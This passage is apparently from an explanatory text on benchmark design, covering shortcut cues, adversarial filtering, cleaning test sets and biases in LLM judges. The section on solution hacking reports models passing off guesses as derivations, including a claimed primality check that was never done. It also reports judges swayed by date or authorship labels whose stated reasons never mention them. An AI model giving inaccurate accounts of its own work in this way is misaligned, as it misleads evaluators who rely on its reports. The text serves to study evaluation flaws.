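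One study used 100 pairs of everyday scenarios to test whether models recognise an unstated constraint or just favour the cautious option. In one version of each pair, the constraint makes the cautious option correct. In the other, a small edit removes the constraint and makes the easier option correct, as when the user has to move a lamp instead of a couch. Ten models each chose between the options seven times for each version.

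| | Chose the cautious option when the constraint applied | When it did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

If a model responds to the constraint in a share *k* of the scenarios, and in the rest chooses the cautious option with probability *b* whether or not the constraint applies, then it chooses that option in *k* + (1 − *k*)*b* of cases with the constraint and (1 − *k*)*b* without it. The difference between these rates is *k*, whatever the value of *b*. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score when the constraint applied, the best of the ten models, but its *k* of 0.82 ranked fourth.

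All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. They still missed many constraints that require an object to be at the destination, as with the car wash. Across the models, accuracy on these was 73%, compared with 92% to 100% for other constraints. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they correctly said "drive" 46% of the time.

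Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven openly available models favoured walking. The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need to bring the car only shifted it by a roughly constant amount. A model that fully applied the constraint would favour driving at every distance. Six models recommended walking at 100 metres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving, but it had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. These seven are mostly smaller than the commercial models in the table, which may behave differently.

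Instructions meant to help the models also looked less effective under paired scoring. On an earlier set of questions without closely matched pairs, GPT-5.4 seemed to do better when told to list the conditions necessary for the goal. On the matched pairs, the same instruction did not change its accuracy on questions with the constraint. On questions without the constraint, GPT-5.4 applied it anyway about 5 percentage points more often. Of 12 combinations of instruction and model chosen in advance, only one produced a statistically reliable gain, of 4 points.

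The grader also has to treat the two versions separately. When Li and colleagues included the constraint in GPT-5.4's marking instructions, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong.

### Repeated videos and misspelled questions

An invariance test can expose a cue that designers built into a system. Cambrian-S is a video system meant to track places and objects over long periods. In one of its benchmarks, the task is to count how many different objects of one kind, such as chairs, appear in a video. The system predicts each frame from earlier ones and starts a new segment when the prediction is badly wrong. It then counts the objects in each segment and combines the counts. This works as long as the video never returns to a room.

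Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, joined ten-minute videos to copies of themselves and had a system count the chairs. The copies added more rooms to walk through but no new chairs, so the correct count stayed the same. The system's score, which reflects how close its count is to the true one, fell from 42.0% to 3.6% with two added copies and to 0% with five. Its counts grew with the number of copies. Its score did not collapse on ordinary videos of the same length, so length was not the cause.

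A score of zero makes the failure look broader than it is. A system that counted perfectly in the first ten minutes and then tripled the total would also score close to zero. The test shows that the method does not recognise a room it has already covered, but gives little evidence of how well it counts the chairs in a new one. The developers of Cambrian-S replied that the experiments were sound and that they knew of this limitation.

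The developers objected more strongly to another finding. Udandarao and colleagues had solved a companion benchmark, which asks in what order an object appeared in four places, with a program that looks at each frame separately and keeps only the four that best match the object. It scored 98.3% on ten-minute videos, while Cambrian-S scored 45%. The developers compared this to using a search command in a test of whether a language model can find one fact in a long document. They had also intended the system to watch the video without knowing the question. That is a fair defence of the benchmark's purpose, but readers cannot tell from the score alone whether a system met that condition.

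Many invariance tests don't deliberately change a particular cue. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces, irrelevant phrases and other changes to well-known benchmarks. A program that relies on word overlap could pass such a test whenever the edit leaves the overlap intact. A failure shows that the wording affects the system's answers, but not which cue the system follows. The table shows how much accuracy two commercial models from 2025 lost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

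| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words, altered spacing | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Spaces, quotation marks or new lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures are for the most damaging edit of each kind on each benchmark, so they are larger than the typical loss. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points over three of the worst word-level edits, and 2.4 points when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning.

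Romanou and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in a model's results came from wording. This share can differ between models with the same score. If a model scores 90% because it always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, none of its variation comes from wording. If it scores 90% because it always gets 80% of the questions right and gets the other 20% right in half of their versions, about 56% of its variation comes from wording. In the study, wording accounted for more than a quarter of the variation for the commercial models and about half for most of the openly available ones.

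A high share need not mean that a model is unusually fragile. As models improve, they get fewer questions wrong in every version, so the wording accounts for more of the little variation that remains. Each model also answered each version only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

Wording can also affect comparisons between models. Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the ranking among six openly available models in 63% of cases. They did not report that figure for the commercial models.

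### Whether an edit makes an item harder

A score can fall after an edit because the new item is harder or less clear, even if the system never used the cue. The usual check is to test people on the same items. Gardner and colleagues did this for four of their ten datasets, having team members answer items that other members had edited.

| Task | Model, original items | Model, edited items | People, original items | People, edited items |
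|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Telling whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Working out whom a passage refers to | 70.5% | 55.4% | 95.2% | 88.4% |
| Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7% | 32.5% | 76.0% | 73.0% |

People did almost as well on the edited film reviews as on the originals, so added difficulty is a poor explanation for the model's loss of nearly 10 points. It is a better explanation for the loss on questions about whom a passage refers to, where people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1. An edit may trouble people and models to different degrees, so subtracting the human loss from the model's would be too simple a correction for difficulty. The two datasets with the largest losses, of 24 and 26 points, had no human comparison.

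The direction of the errors can be more informative than their number. If an edit only makes items harder, the errors should go both ways, but if a system follows a cue, they should go towards the answer that the cue suggests. People found HANS harder than MNLI, with online workers averaging 76% on HANS compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well whether the overlap suggested the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), while BERT went from nearly perfect to far below chance. Three people trained in linguistics averaged 97%, so the items did have clear answers.

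Ambiguity is a greater risk with practical advice, where both options may be reasonable. Li and colleagues had five people judge each version of 141 candidate scenarios and required at least four of them to agree on the best option, which left 100 scenarios. This makes the answers more trustworthy, but it also makes the human raters look better in the comparison, because the same judgements were used to select the scenarios.

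Romanou and colleagues checked whether their edits left the correct answer unchanged, and found that 99.8% of the sampled items kept all the information needed. A language model made most of those judgements, and experts reviewed the riskiest edits. The check does not show that a question full of typos is as easy to read as the original, so part of the drop in performance on such questions may come from difficulty that people would also have.

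## Building test sets with fewer usable cues

A designer who discovers a cue can rewrite the items that contain it, but the test set is likely to contain other cues that nobody has noticed. Designers have therefore used models to find items whose cues reveal the answer, or asked people to write items that a model gets wrong. They have also changed the answer format and replaced old items with new ones.

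### Filtering out predictable items

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a small test of common sense that asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Experts wrote the sentences in pairs like this to defeat programs that rely on word associations, yet by 2019 language models were answering about 90% of a variant correctly.

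Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that cues explained part of that success and built a much larger test of the same kind. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions, and other workers confirmed that about 53,000 were valid. The researchers then ran an algorithm called AFLite, a form of adversarial filtering, which means removing items that a simple or existing model can already predict. It works as follows:

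1. Train a language model on a small share of the items (6,000 here) and discard them. Use the model to turn each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Choose 10,000 items at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings. This is a simple program that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and picks an answer according to the total. Let it predict the answers to all the other items, and do this 64 times with different random choices.
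3. Score each item by the share of correct predictions from the classifiers that did not train on it.
4. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75, and return to step 2. Stop when fewer than 500 items reach that score.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers would not have trained on a given item. If 40 of those 50 predict its answer correctly, the item scores 0.8 and may be removed. Repeating the rounds matters because removing some items changes how well the rest predict one another.

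One of the removed sentences was about a monkey that loved playing with some balls and ignored some blocks "because he found them exciting", where "them" means the balls. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so a program can link "them" to the balls without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. Counting single words would miss this pattern, because it depends on where the positive words appear in the sentence.

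After AFLite filtering, 12,282 items remained. RoBERTa, the best model tested, scored 79.1% on them, and people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa saw only the words near the pronoun's position, it scored 50.0%, which is chance.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested whether AFLite removes cues. They made artificial data that a linear classifier could not classify, then added a cue to 75% of the examples, which made linear classification possible. After filtering, the task was again hard for the linear classifier, but a more flexible classifier could still solve it. They also applied AFLite to SNLI, using RoBERTa for the embeddings.

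| Accuracy on SNLI | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Filtering also shrank the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, but this explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen items. A single round of filtering with one model lowered RoBERTa's score less, to 72.1%.

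The items left after filtering still contained cues. Assuming the three labels remained equally common, the hypothesis-only version achieved 65% of the full model's above-chance score before filtering and 52% afterwards. Filtering made the test much harder for both versions but reduced this share only modestly.

Models trained on a more lightly filtered SNLI provide better evidence that AFLite removes some cues. On HANS items where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it, RoBERTa scored 46% after training on the filtered data, 28% after training on all of SNLI, and 20% after training on a random subset the same size as the filtered set.

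People also scored 10 points lower on the filtered SNLI items, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may discard genuinely easy items. AFLite's predictability score does not distinguish items that are predictable because of a cue from items that are predictable because the model behind the embeddings has the relevant skill. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that filtering can therefore remove whole skills from a test. If the filter model handles passive sentences well, most of them may disappear, and a later model that cannot handle them will lose few points.

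AFLite can also undo the protection that paired items give against cues, because it often removed one sentence of a WinoGrande pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimate that about a third of the remaining questions have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at just over half.

Later models soon did better on WinoGrande. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* cites a system's score of 91.2% but argues that there had been little progress in common sense. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4. These scores alone do not show whether the models had more common sense or had found cues that AFLite missed.

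### Writing items that a model gets wrong

Designers can let people test each item against a model as they write it, instead of filtering finished items. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial NLI* to build ANLI, the benchmark on which models lost most of their advantage over guessing when the nouns were missing.

Each writer received a short passage and a target label, such as contradiction, and wrote a hypothesis to match. The writer saw the model's prediction immediately and, if it was correct, tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later rounds. If the model was wrong, at least two other people checked whether the label fitted, and the writer earned a bonus if it did. The test set contains only items that the model got wrong and the checkers confirmed. Some writers' items appear only in the test set, so that a model cannot have learned those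 writers' habits during training.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items and asked people to fool it. Confirmed errors fell from 18% of the hypotheses in the first round to about 8% in the second, and writers needed more attempts to find them. The writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third. The table shows how BERT and RoBERTa performed when trained only on SNLI and MNLI.

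| Model | MNLI | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT scored zero because the test includes only items that this same model got wrong. RoBERTa was better than BERT on MNLI, but it did worse in the later rounds, when people wrote items to fool other versions of RoBERTa. In those rounds, both models scored below the 33% expected from guessing, so many items must lead them to a wrong answer.

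Asking writers to fool a model can introduce new cues. If writers discover that the model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, they can fool it repeatedly by writing true hypotheses that contain "not", and the word then becomes a cue for entailment. Nie and colleagues report that models given only the hypotheses did poorly on the ANLI test sets, so single-sentence cues of this kind were apparently not strong there.

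### How the choice of filter affects comparisons

Bowman and Dahl argue that filtering against a model can reward later models for being different from it, even if they are no better. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If the designer keeps only the 100 items that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%, although they tied on the full test. Model C, which got only 80% of the full test right, scores about 80% and also appears far better than A.

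Adding B to the filter makes the comparison between A and B fair. If the designer removes the 810 items that both answer correctly, 190 remain, and A and B each get 90 of those right, or 47%. But C, whose errors are unrelated to theirs, still scores 80%. Real models share many errors, which reduces the distortion, but a developer could still exploit it by building a model that fails on different items.

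In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how the choice of filter model distorts results by running AFLite on four benchmarks with each of 18 models as the filter. Stronger filter models generally produced harder tests. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but no model scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also varied with the filter, and a model did especially badly when it shared its original pretraining with the filter model.

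Some of the changes in ranking may be noise. After strong filtering of MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so close together that a few items can change a model's rank. If so, the filter is less unfair to particular models, but the filtered test is still poor for comparing them.

Phang and colleagues also found that AFLite kept a disproportionate number of items on which human labellers disagreed. Filtering can likewise raise the share of items with wrong answer keys. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have the wrong key, and a filter removes three quarters of the sound items but none of the faulty ones. That leaves 245 sound items and 20 faulty ones, so the share of faulty items rises from 2% to 7.5%, and a capable model loses points on those items for answering correctly.

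Difficulty created in this way may not last, either. According to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), most models of 2018 did poorly on SWAG, a common-sense test filtered against them, but BERT soon "solved" it. Bowman and Dahl would rather have designers collect better items, check the labels more carefully and make tests large enough to detect small improvements. They estimate that reliably distinguishing 80% from 81% accuracy takes a few thousand items, which is more than many tests have left after filtering.

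### Training on the test set

A filter given the whole item may be using the skill the test is meant to measure. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in tests of vision by giving their filter no pictures or videos, so its predictions must come from the text.

They use cross-validation. The designer divides the test into five parts, trains a language model on the questions and answers in four of them, and has it answer the fifth. After five rounds, the model has answered every question without having trained on it. Each question's score indicates how easily the model can work out its answer from other questions in the test. The advice to train on the test set applies only to designers checking a benchmark, since a developer who did this before reporting a model's score would be cheating.

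Brown and colleagues compared a small language model's scores before and after this training. Changes come from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen because they need the picture) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
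| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (academic questions with pictures) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

An ordinary test without images would not have revealed some of these differences. On MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, the untrained model scored about 25%, roughly the score expected from guessing. After training, its score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

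Some of the cues in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the two benchmarks with large gains, were simple. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions had the answer "2". When CV-Bench questions asked whether books or another object was closer, the answer was the books in 60 of 64 cases. Some objects also vary little in size, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's length from the other dishwashers in the test.

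The smaller model learned almost nothing from MMMU's text, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the test's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues think GPT-4o mostly used knowledge from its earlier training. A small gain from training on the text therefore doesn't show that a test needs its images, and a designer needs to try strong models without images as well as training a small one.

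Brown and colleagues tested whether removing predictable questions helps, using LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had trained on questions similar to those in VSI-Bench. The model scored 57.1 on the benchmark with the videos and 44.7 without them, a gap of 12.4 points. They then wrote filters for each type of question, based on statistics such as how common an answer was, and removed 54% of the benchmark. The scores fell to 48.7 and 32.0, so the gap grew to 16.7. Removing as many questions at random left the gap at about 12.4.

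An automatic version repeatedly removes the highest-scoring questions and retrains the filter. When it removed the same number of questions, it widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, where the filter had learned little, the automatic version had about the same effect as removing questions at random.

The filtered VSI-Bench still has usable cues. Without the videos, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 20.3 on it before training on similar questions and 32.0 afterwards. The filters also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their cross-validation on the filtered version, and they recommend doing so before releasing any refined version.

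The choice of filter also affects which questions are removed. A random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, selected 1,000 questions, which included only 68 of the 200 that the language model marked for removal. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 39 questions.

A filter that sees only text also cannot find cues in the pictures. The Cambrian-S team exposed flaws in older benchmarks with programs that saw only the text, a single frame or written captions. They tried general long-video methods on their own test of the order in which an object appears, but none exploited the test's construction as directly as Udandarao and colleagues' program, which picked out the four relevant frames.

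### Cleaning a benchmark for a chosen group of models

Asadi and colleagues, who measured how well models answer questions about missing images, also propose B-Clean, a way to clean existing benchmarks. The tester gives every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without its images and removes any question that at least one model answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional extra step trains a text-only model on the removed questions, together with any public training set, and removes any remaining questions it can answer.

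Without the optional step, B-Clean removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

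Asadi and colleagues point out that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. The new gaps between second and third are about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM, so they could easily be due to chance.

Lucky guesses also make B-Clean remove too much. On a perfect test with four options, where nobody can do better than guess without the image, three models guessing independently would still eliminate

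1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 58%

of the questions. With five options the figure is 49%. A removal rate of 75% therefore does not mean that cues or memory had compromised three quarters of MMMU-Pro. AFLite is less vulnerable to this because it scores each item on dozens of predictions. B-Clean could reduce the problem by asking each model several times with the options in a different order.

The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret on their own. MicroVQA questions have five options, so scores of 15% to 23% are close to the 20% expected from guessing. Such scores could mean that the models make little use of the microscope images, or that the remaining questions are unusually difficult or have faulty answer keys. Asadi and colleagues accept that the scores are meaningful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. A new model would have an unfair advantage, like model C in the earlier example,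 so testers have to clean the benchmark again whenever they add one.

### Changing the format or replacing the items

Taking the options out of a multiple-choice test removes every cue in their wording. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* recommends answer matching, in which the model writes its own answer and a grader, often another language model, checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. The method suits questions with one short correct answer. A question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" makes no sense without its options, and a question with several good answers needs a reference that covers them all. The score also depends on how well the grader recognises equivalent answers.

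Removing the answer options does not remove cues from the questions. Many of VSI-Bench's questions ask for a number and offer no options, yet training a model on the test's text raised its score on them by 21.9 points, compared with 13.6 on the multiple-choice questions. The model could still learn which numbers were common for which objects.

Generating new items by computer makes it harder for a model to remember the answers, but items from the same generator may all share its regularities. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates and different rooms, and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them, so most of the improvement did not depend on seeing the videos. A designer can reduce such regularities by choosing the mix of answers before generating the questions, for instance by including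 as many rooms with five chairs as with two.

Keeping a test private also protects it from memorisation but not from cues. Asadi and colleagues call for private or regularly updated benchmarks, but their text-only model for chest X-ray questions compared as well with its rivals on a private test set as on the public one. The private questions presumably followed the same patterns as the public ones it had learned from. Newly written items have the same weakness if their writers follow the old instructions, as the new MNLI-style sentence pairs showed.

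### A procedure for test designers

These methods work better in combination, and the order matters because a filter can magnify errors that were already in the test.

1. Write down what the test should measure, what information a solver should need and which kinds of prior knowledge are acceptable.
2. Use many writers or several generators, with varied examples in the instructions. Balance the answers within each type of question, and write items in pairs that share their wording but have different answers.
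3. Have several people answer every item without seeing the key. Correct or remove faulty and ambiguous items before using any model as a filter.
4. Look for cues with more than one method. Train a model on partial inputs by cross-validation, keeping all questions about the same scene or text in the same part. Try strong existing models on the same partial inputs, and write the simplest program that might solve the task.
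5. Read the items that these checks flag. Rewrite them or rebalance their answers where possible, and keep those that are easy for a legitimate reason.
6. If some items still have to go, compare the result with removing the same number at random. Check that people still do well and that every skill is still represented, then repeat step 4.
7. Report scores on both the full and the filtered test, and name the models used as filters. Keep some newly written items private to check for memorisation.

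## Grading that rewards how an answer looks

Removing cues from the questions does not help if the grader relies on cues in the answers. A grader can judge a model's reasoning only from what the model wrote. A correct final answer, a thorough-looking explanation or an expert's name often accompanies good work, so a grader may give credit for these features even when the work is poor.

### Correct answers without the intended reasoning

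Many science and mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, because this takes little effort and a correct answer to a hard problem usually means that the solver worked it out. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied the exceptions, which they call solution hacking. A model hacks a problem if it gets the right answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut such as a guess instead of the reasoning that the problem is meant to test.

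One chemistry problem asked for a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate, found that it fitted and stopped. It got full credit, although it never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%) to rule them out. In a similar problem, a model first derived an equation from the data, then tested a candidate against every condition and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Ren and colleagues do not count that as a hack, although the model also tried out a compound.

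They apply three criteria. The replaced step must be one the problem is meant to test. The method must avoid the intended ability, not just use it in an unexpected way. The written reasoning must fail to establish the answer.

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists. They also collected 603 solutions to easier problems for comparison. A panel of three language models flagged 2.2% of the solutions to the easier problems as hacks, compared with 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

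These percentages include wrong answers, even though the definition requires a correct one, because the panel did not know which answers were correct. The easy set also used only strong models, while the harder sets included weaker ones such as GPT-4.1. When Ren and colleagues counted only the strongest current version from each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, a smaller but still large increase.

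Difficulty does not fully explain the rate, which was only 16% on PHYBench, one of the hardest sets, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula, but they have not shown that this caused the difference.

### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

To estimate how much hacking raises a score, Ren and colleagues calculate derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all problems that a model solves correctly without a hack:

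adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − *h*),

where *h* is the share of the model's correct answers that the panel flagged. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those answers. Its adjusted accuracy is therefore 48.1% × 0.79, or 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
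| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place among the eleven models to third, behind Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the panel's three judges, and no model judged its own solutions. A Gemini solution therefore counted as flagged only if both other judges flagged it, whereas a GPT-5.5 solution needed two votes out of three. This rule could only lower Gemini's rate of flagged solutions. Ren and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.7-Max.

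To check the panel, Ren and colleagues had specialists with PhDs label 300 solutions. The panel found 61% of the hacks the experts had confirmed (63 of 103) and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered sound (32 of 190). Because the panel missed more hacks than it falsely reported, Ren and colleagues treat all their hacking rates as lower bounds.

That does not follow from the error rates alone. If the true rate is *t*, a panel with these error rates flags

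0.61*t* + 0.17(1 − *t*)

of all solutions. This is more than *t* whenever *t* is below about 30%. If a model hacked 10% of the time, for example, the panel would flag about 21% of its solutions.

Another calculation supports the claim better. The 300 solutions deliberately included extra suspicious ones, which distorts both error rates. Ren and colleagues corrected for this using an earlier version of the detector, and the estimated hack rates for the three strongest models they had then tested rose in all subjects. In mathematics the rate rose from 31% to about 37%. The detector probably undercounted hacks by those models overall, but this does not show that it undercounted them for every model, or among correct answers, which are the only ones that affect the adjusted score.

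Also, only one expert labelled each solution. The experts rechecked their own labels, but nobody knows how often two of them would have agreed. The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of solutions, and some of the disagreements may be the experts' mistakes or matters of opinion. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the experts found some cases borderline and that about 3% of the problems were faulty. The language models varied considerably in strictness. On one sample, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each flagged about 26% of the solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

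### When searching is a legitimate method

An example from Ren and colleagues shows how hard it is to define a hack. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied sets of six nearby primes until one set gave the original number. They call this a hack, partly because the search shows only that the primes have the right product.

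But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so finding six primes with the right product proves that they are the correct answer. The search can count as a hack only if the problem was meant to test a particular method, and a solver cannot tell which method from a request for six primes.

As with the football rule for German cities, whether a method counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the question. Ren and colleagues accept that the same method can be a hack in one problem and legitimate in another. They allow a solver to try candidates if this is an accepted method and covers every possibility. An early version of their detector flagged 75.5% of solutions to questions that test factual knowledge, even though such questions are meant to be answered from memory. They therefore recommend adjusted accuracy only for problems that are meant to test a derivation.

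Ren and colleagues also tested instructions that rule out hacks. They told three models to derive their answers and let them decline any problem they could not solve rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the flagged share fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell 8.2 points, from 41.5% to 33.3%, but adjusted accuracy fell only 3.4 points, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost score had come from hacks.

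The results varied by type of problem. In physics, the strictest instructions lowered adjusted accuracy from 26.7% to 20.9%, so the models gave up on some problems they could have solved properly. In competition mathematics, milder instructions raised it from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that the models could derive some answers they would otherwise have guessed.

A model can also respond to such instructions by making a guess look like a derivation, and the detector may miss this. Ren and colleagues studied cases where an early detector disagreed with the experts. They found that the detector mostly checked whether the text read like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had done the essential steps. In one solution, the model claimed to have tested exhaustively whether a number was prime. The detector accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that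 the number is 23² × 1,867.

### Labels that sway LLM judges

Requests for essays, stories or advice have no single correct answer, so testers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or compares other models' answers. They usually give the judge two answers to the same request and have it pick the better one.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether false labels affect this choice. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts, and changed only the labels. In one test, they labelled the first text as dating from 2025 and the second from 1950, then swapped the labels. In another, they labelled one text as written by a person and the other by a language model.

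The verdict shift is how much more often a judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label. If a judge chooses the first text in 65 of 100 pairs when it is labelled new and in 35 when labelled old, the shift is 30 points. At least 30 verdicts must have changed, and possibly more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. Each judge also gave a short reason for its choice, and the acknowledgement rate is the share of these reasons that mention the label.

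The table shows the results for creative writing.

| Judge | Shift towards "new" | Reasons that mention the date | Shift towards "human" | Reasons that mention the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% |

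All six judges favoured texts labelled as new or human, but they hardly ever gave the label as a reason. On the factual questions, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%, yet their verdicts shifted by 37 and 32 points. A tester therefore cannot rule out a label's influence just because the judge does not mention it, and a judge that does mention it is not necessarily less affected. Labels giving the author's gender caused only small shifts, in no consistent direction.

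A judge sometimes has good reason to use a label. An answer about medicine from 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge that cannot check a fact might reasonably trust a recent source more. This reasoning is weaker for a story, because the judge can read all of it and its date does not change how good the writing is. The smallest shifts are also uncertain, because with 100 pairs a shift of 6 or 7 points can depend on as few as six or seven verdicts. Testers can easily hide these labels, but they cannot hide features of the text itself.

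### Newer judges

The six judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study are older models, and newer ones seem less sensitive to some cues. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges with a wide range of misleading cues and reported an average sensitivity of 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025.

Judges may also be swayed by the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released up to March 2026 and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that ignores order should choose the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of this, while GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19.2 points away. Newer models were not always better, since the older GPT-4o was closer than GPT-5.4, at 4.5 points.

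Repeating a test does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent even though it ignored the answers' quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had reliability scores above 0.95 when they judged the same items again, but their choices between the first and second answers were more than 10 points away from an even split.

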